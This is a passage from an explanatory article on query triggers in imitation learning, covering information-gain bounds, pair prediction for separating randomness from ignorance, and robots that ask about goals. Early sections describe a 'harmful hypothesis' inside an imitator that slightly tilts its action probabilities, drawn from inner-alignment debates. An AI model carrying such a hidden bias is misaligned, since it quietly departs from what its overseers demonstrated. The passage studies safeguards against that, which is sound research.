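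This is because the bound grows with 1/α³, whereas the evidence the imitator needs grows with ln(1/α), and because it grows with 1/w, the prior odds against the truth, instead of their logarithm. Cohen and colleagues compare this with prediction by the single most probable hypothesis, whose errors can also grow with 1/w when the false hypotheses fail one at a time, as in Christiano's case. They call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. Since α has to be below w, the bound in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies it by 16. In the simulation, every answer tested all the hypotheses at once, so the imitator never had to rule them out one by one.

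They suggest informally that a designer could start with a long run of demonstrations and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true policy would then usually begin with a large weight, unless most of the hypotheses behave very similarly during that run.

### Small departures hidden in randomness

A harmful hypothesis could be this exception, because it can match a random demonstrator except for slightly different action probabilities. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow quadratically in that case.

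In the earlier example, the demonstrator takes a harmful action on 1% of steps and the harmful hypothesis predicts 2%. Each answer gives 0.0031 nats of evidence on average, so the imitator needs about 10,300 answers to reach odds of 10¹⁴ against that hypothesis. Under the lowest-probability rule, the imitator queries on only one step in a hundred, because the two hypotheses differ by one percentage point, so ruling out the harmful one takes about a million steps.

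The hypothesis gains little in that time. The imitator takes the harmful action on its own with the lower probability, 1%. It queries the demonstrator on 1% of steps, where she takes the action at her usual rate, bringing the total to 1.01%. Over a million steps, that is about 100 extra harmful actions, on top of the roughly 10,300 she would have taken herself.

An information-gain trigger does worse here. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, the expected gain from an answer is about 0.0009 nats, so a trigger with a threshold of 0.01 nats never fires. An imitator that acts on its forecast would then take the harmful action on 1.5% of steps indefinitely, 1.5 times as often as the demonstrator. Lowering the threshold below 0.0009 would fix this case, but the trigger could still miss a false hypothesis that differs less from the demonstrator.

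A false hypothesis that is closer to the truth can have more total influence, because the imitator takes longer to reject it. At the pillar, the imitator's behaviour shifts by half of the hypothesis's error. If the hypothesis gives "left" a probability of 0.6, the share of walks on the left rises from 50% to 55%, which adds about 800 left walks before the imitator rejects the hypothesis. At 0.51, the share rises only to 50.5%, but the shift lasts for 16 million visits and adds about 80,000. At 0.501, it adds 8 million. The harm is limited because the walker might have made any one of these walks herself.

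Cohen made a similar point in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the imitator never drops the honest hypothesis, a harmful one can't make it take a forbidden action. The harmful hypothesis can only lower the probability of an action it disfavours, which raises the probability of others the demonstrator would also take. How bad this is depends on the demonstrator's range of ordinary actions. Which side of a pillar an imitator favours matters little, but a long run of slightly biased recommendations or investments might matter a good deal.

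Researchers disagree about whether such hypotheses are likely to arise. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against several arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. If they are right, a slightly tilted hypothesis is mostly a problem of accuracy.

Mistaken departures from the demonstrator's policy compound even when each is small, so the relevant risk is the chance of a disaster over the imitator's whole lifetime. As long as the true policy stays among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator takes each action with at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability. If θ is 0.01, a particular sequence of 100 actions can be at most 2.7 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, but a sequence of 1,000 actions could in principle be 21,000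 times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But the guarantee is weak because it depends on the bound on cubes. With the travel agency's numbers, it limits only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), even over a single step.

In the same discussion, Christiano asked for a stronger guarantee, that a catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. He thought the number of queries would have to grow at least as fast as 1/ε, and Cohen doubted that one could do better. Cohen believed his approach could provide such a guarantee but hadn't proved it. His closest bound had a constant of about 40 and also depended on the prior weight of the true policy. He thought it 75% likely that this was a weakness of the proof rather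 than the algorithm.

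## Finding out whether the human is random

So far, we have counted answers as if the walker's choices at a pillar were independent draws from fixed probabilities. But they may have a cause that the imitator can't see. Suppose a leak wets the floor on one side of the pillar, the side changes from day to day, and the walker always takes the dry side. An imitator without a moisture sensor sees her go left on about half the days and right on the others, just as it would if she tossed a coin.

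Watching her once a day for more days doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same record. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* gives an X-ray example. A model can't tell a large group of scans apart, so it gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. Perhaps every scan is ambiguous and doctors would split over each one, or perhaps half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases.

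### Two answers in the same place

The explanations differ in what the walker would do if she faced the same situation again. Suppose the imitator queries her twice on the same morning and the answers are independent. They agree half the time if she tosses a coin, and always if she follows the dry floor. One disagreement refutes the claim that she always takes the dry side. If she tosses a coin, the chance that ten such pairs all agree is 1 in 1,024.

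She may also do something in between, such as taking the dry side 80% of the time. If p is her probability of going left on a particular morning, she goes left twice with probability p². Averaged over mornings, this gives the share of left-left pairs, and so

**variance of p = share of left-left pairs − (share of left walks)²**

The variance of p measures how much her probabilities change with things the imitator can't see. In the table, the leak is on each side equally often.

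| Walker | Left walks | Agreeing pairs | Variance from the hidden cause | Variance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Takes the dry side 80% of the time | 50% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Always takes the dry side | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The case in the middle row is the hardest to detect. It takes about 100 pairs to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the agreement rate is 68% rather than 50%.

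### Letting the model see one answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this comparison into a way of training a model. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. The method has four steps:

1. For each training situation, collect two independent answers from the process the model is to imitate.
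2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the situation, and the second from the situation together with the first answer.
3. When the model later proposes an action, compute its probability as a first answer, p₁.
4. Compute the probability of the same action as a second answer, p₂, as if an expert had just given it as the first.

The human has to answer twice only during training. At the pillar, a well-trained model gives "left" a p₁ of 0.5 for both kinds of walker. For the coin-flipper, seeing one answer doesn't help predict the next, so p₂ is also 0.5. For the walker who always takes the dry side, the first answer shows which side that is, so p₂ is 1.

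Johnson and colleagues derive two scores from these numbers. The variance p₁ × (p₂ − p₁) is 0 for the coin-flipper and 0.25 for the walker who always takes the dry side, as in the table. The confidence p₁/p₂ is 1 for the coin-flipper and 0.5 for the walker. If the model predicts pairs accurately, the chance that it has proposed something the expert would never do is at most one minus the confidence. For the walker, that limit is 50%, which is how often "left" leads into the water.

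The limit can be much too cautious. For the walker who takes the dry side 80% of the time, the confidence is about 0.74, so the limit is 26%, even though she does sometimes take each side. A trigger that queries whenever the limit exceeds 5% would query the other two walkers but not the coin-flipper.

The guarantee behind these scores is about *calibration*. A model is calibrated if events it forecasts at 50% happen half the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It is *second-order calibrated* if it also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Their proof doesn't require the true policy to be among the model's hypotheses, whereas the limit on queries for an information-gain trigger does. But the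 guarantee requires calibrated forecasts of pairs, which training only approximates.

### How well pair prediction works

The main experiment used 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels, so a blurred picture that divides people should be treated as ambiguous rather than as a gap in the model's knowledge. In a harder version, Johnson and colleagues added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The table compares each method's estimated variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities. The two should match.

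| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating people as deterministic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Raw scores as amounts of evidence | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's variance was the same in both versions although its error nearly tripled, so a trigger based on that variance would have missed the change. Treating people as deterministic, as the hypotheses in an earlier section did, overstated ignorance by a factor of two in one version and four in the other. The last row is the kind of estimate that the robot system INSIGHT used. The pair-prediction row shows the better of two networks. The other network's estimate was 0.052 against an actual 0.068, which is closer than any of the alternatives.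 Accuracy on the original labels was 94.9% for both the better pair predictor and the ensemble.

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests about digits of π, each with two randomly chosen true replies, such as naming the digit, spelling it or saying whether it is even. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. For the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, its confidence was 0.53 for a reply that the digit was even and 0.094 for one that spelled out "seven". With no knowledge of the digit, these values should be close to 0.5 and 0.1. The style of the reply hardly affects the ratio, because seeing one reply doesn't make the phrasing of another much easier to predict. The score therefore discounts differences in wording without grouping replies by meaning.

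For most replies, the share of false statements was at or slightly below the predicted limit. Some confidences exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases they reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had produced a malformed reply. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting a reply if its confidence is far above or far below 1.

### More answers per situation

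Pairs of answers identify the variance of the demonstrator's hidden probabilities but not their whole distribution. Suppose that at every pillar a walker takes her preferred side 80% of the time, and the imitator can't see which side she prefers. A second walker tosses a coin at 64% of pillars, always goes left at 18% and always goes right at 18%. Both produce 68% agreeing pairs and a variance of 0.09, and their triples of answers also have the same distribution. Four answers all agree 41% of the time for the first walker and 44% for the second. The difference affects a trigger based on information gain, because one answer gives about 0.19 nats of information about the pillar in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

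*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* extends the pair method to k answers per situation. The error in its estimates of the hidden distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of actions. By its theorem, about 1,000 pairs are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability when the choice is between two sides. For the 16 possible messages at the travel agency, about 19,500 pairs or 540,000 sets of four answers are enough. These amounts are for each group of situations that the model treats alike, and less data may be enough.

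An existing model can also be corrected with pairs after training. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with n pairs, the error in measuring how well a model's reported variance matches reality shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. The result covers models that add a little random noise to their reported numbers before anyone uses them.

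In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so the networks' disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74. They also used 300 labelling tasks with votes from 20 crowd workers each, and looked for tasks on which two new workers would disagree. Workers disagreed on 46.4 of every 100 tasks selected using the corrected scores, compared with 30.9 when only the forecast was corrected and 49.8 with the best possible selection. But the researchers constructed the model's scores so that neither the forecast nor the variance alone would reveal the answer. The test therefore shows that the correction works on real votes, but is weaker evidence of how much it would help an ordinary trained model.

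In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a similar check of whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches how far a model's predictions scatter around the truth. Methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this check, which supports testing the uncertainty estimate separately before basing a trigger on it.

### People who remember, and people who vary

All of this depends on the second answer being independent of the first. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend the pair method from labels to numbers, such as steering angles, though they had laboratory measurements in mind. They use the *covariance* of the two answers, which measures how much the answers vary together. For steering values of −1 and +1, the covariance is 0 for the coin-flipper and 1 for the walker who always takes the dry side.

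They also prove that if the second answer is a copy of the first, the covariance equals the total variance, and the method can no longer separate chance from ignorance. The same happens if a person remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent. Suppose a coin-flipper repeats herself on 30% of second queries and tosses again on the rest. Her answers agree 65% of the time, and the imitator attributes 30% of the variance to a hidden cause that doesn't exist. The confidence for each side is about 0.77, so a trigger with a 5% limit would never stop querying her.

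Other people vary on purpose, as the travel agency's clients do when they want something different from last night. If a walker repeats her previous side only 30% of the time, the share of left-left pairs is 15% and the estimated variance is −0.10. A true variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a useful sign that the answers weren't independent. Neither paper uses negative estimates this way. Johnson and colleagues sometimes got them because their models had overfitted a small data set, and they added a penalty to discourage them. Foglia and colleagues suggest ignoring the covariance's sign and using its size, which would make deliberate variety look like the model's ignorance.

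It is better to give the imitator a record of her last walk. If she strictly alternates between left and right, her choices look random without this record but are perfectly predictable with it. Asking her twice is an awkward way to test this, because her first answer becomes the last walk when she gives the second. A simulator can reset the situation completely. With a real person, the imitator can only describe the history in the question ("you went left yesterday") and hope that she answers as she would have acted.

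Another weakness of the covariance is that it detects only differences in the walker's average action. Suppose the imitator can't tell a pillar from an empty corridor, and the walker steers −1 or +1 at random at the pillar and 0 in the corridor. Her average is 0 in both places, so the covariance is 0 and the imitator seems to have nothing left to learn. Sorting the steering values into bins and using the method for labels avoids this, because pairs of zeros are then more common than expected by chance.

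### Whom to ask again, and when

Waiting a month before the second query gives the walker time to forget her first answer, but the leak may also move in that time, and then the two answers would be about different situations. The next table shows the agreement rate for several causes, assuming that the walker forgets within a month and that everyone avoids water.

| Cause of the first choice | Same person, at once | Same person, a month later | Another person, at once |
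|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss, then repeats what she remembers | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Leak that moves from day to day | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Leak that stays in one place | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Personal habit (half the people go left, half right) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The three columns together separate all five causes, though no single column does. Real people will show a mix of the causes, so the imitator has to estimate the proportions from intermediate rates, which takes many more answers.

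The choice of person also determines what the experiment measures. The labels in the picture experiment came from different people, so they measure how much people differ from one another, not whether any one person would change her answer. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* treats the labels of several experts as independent draws, which is right for a model that should imitate the group. If the model should imitate one person, that assumption would count her fixed habit as chance. If several people take turns as the demonstrator, the imitator should at least record who gave each answer.

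Habits can also change. Suppose a walker goes left 80% of the time in spring and 20% of the time in autumn. Over the whole year she looks like a coin-flipper. But two answers from the same week agree 68% of the time, while an answer from each season agree only 32% of the time. An imitator that became confident in spring and stopped asking would never discover the change. If it keeps querying on a random 1% of visits, it will eventually detect the change, but slowly. For a coin-flipper who starts going left 80% of the time, each answer provides about 0.19 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that she has changed takes about 36 answers, or 3,600 visits.

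### When asking stays useful

The leak raises a more serious problem for triggers that stop firing when there is nothing left to learn. An imitator that has watched the walker take one walk a day for years may have concluded that her choices are fair coin flips. Its expected information gain is then 0, and the lowest-probability rule lets it act without asking. It walks into the water about half the time, which the walker never does.

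A query here can't improve the imitator's forecasts for tomorrow, because the leak will have moved by then. But the answer still shows which side is dry today, so asking every day is sensible if wet floors are dangerous. Pair prediction would detect this case, because its confidence stays at 0.5 however much data the model has seen. This method classifies the uncertainty as epistemic, but only a moisture sensor would reduce it. A designer who sees persistently low confidence at a pillar should therefore check the sensors before collecting more demonstrations.

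Johnson and colleagues simulated a similar situation with a frozen lake that has one unsafe patch, in a different place each time. The experts always know where the patch is and take short cuts that avoid it, but it is visible to the model only half the time. An ordinary imitator that can't see the patch would learn to cross the lake at random. The researchers trained their model on pairs of complete routes with the same patch location, which also allows each step to depend on earlier ones. When the patch was visible, the model crossed the lake as the experts did. When it was hidden, the confidence for routes across the lake was too low, so the model rejected them and walked round.

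These are sample routes, not measured accident rates, so they only show that the method can work. The lake also has a route that is safe wherever the patch is. The pillar has no such route because one side is always wet, so an imitator there would have to ask or wait. Collecting pairs was easy in the simulation because the patch could stay still for both demonstrations. In a real building, the designer would need to collect both walks on the same morning without knowing in advance that the morning matters.

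### Asking a different question

Each query so far has been a request for the demonstrator to act. Other questions can give more information per answer, but the model then has to rely on what she says about herself.

If the imitator asks whether the other side would have been fine too, the coin-flipper says yes and the walker avoiding the leak says no. A single reply can replace many pairs, and a yes can create the kind of option class that Chernova's robot had to infer from conflicting demonstrations. The reply doesn't reveal how often the demonstrator takes each side. She could state a percentage, and if her estimate were typically off by ten percentage points, it would be as informative as about 25 observed walks. But the woman at the travel agency couldn't write down the probabilities she goes by, and people's estimates of their own habits may be less accurate than that. Asking the walker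 why she went left could uncover the leak immediately, though the imitator would need to understand the explanation and have a sensor that could detect the leak.

Sometimes the imitator doesn't know which goal the person has in mind. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a robot that chooses between acting, asking about the goal and asking for a physical correction. It works as follows:

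1. The robot samples ten plans from its policy and uses a learned model to predict what each would lead to.
2. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and the robot merges plans with the same description.
3. The robot estimates how well each outcome fits the user's instruction, and includes "none of the above" as an option.
4. It keeps every option above a threshold, which the researchers set on 80 example cases so that the kept options include all the right ones at least 85% of the time.
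5. If one outcome remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user which is meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes control and the robot learns from the correction.

This matches the question to the problem better than a single trigger does. Merging plans by outcome removes harmless variety, such as different ways of grasping a cup, and a user who can answer in a sentence doesn't have to steer the robot.

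In the tests, people had to help on a smaller share of steps than with either HG-DAgger, where a person watches the robot and intervenes when necessary, or EnsembleDAgger, where a person helps when several policies disagree.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in one of two bins | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block in one of two holes | 5% | 6% | 26% |
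| Putting a nut on a peg (simulation) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The comparison counts a written question to the user as one step of human help, which favors the new method because reading and answering a question probably takes longer than one step of steering. But it also leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot under HG-DAgger, which understates the human effort that method requires.

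On the cup task, with 20 ambiguous instructions, the robot succeeded 50% of the time when it chose a plan without calibrated uncertainty, 65% when it could also ask about the goal, and 80% after it had learned from corrections. Each step is a difference of only three runs. When Yuan and colleagues gave the other methods the same number of corrections, those methods had trouble preserving the robot's existing skills, and some were left with only one way of doing the block task. An imitator that has to preserve the variety in a person's behavior should therefore be tested for that variety after each round of training.

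The method still has no way to represent a user who has no preference. It treats "move the cup to a bin" as ambiguous, because both bins fit, and asks which one the user wants. The user's reply replaces the original instruction, and the robot checks the options again, repeating this until only one is left. If the user replies that either bin will do, both options still fit, so under the published rule the robot would have to ask again.
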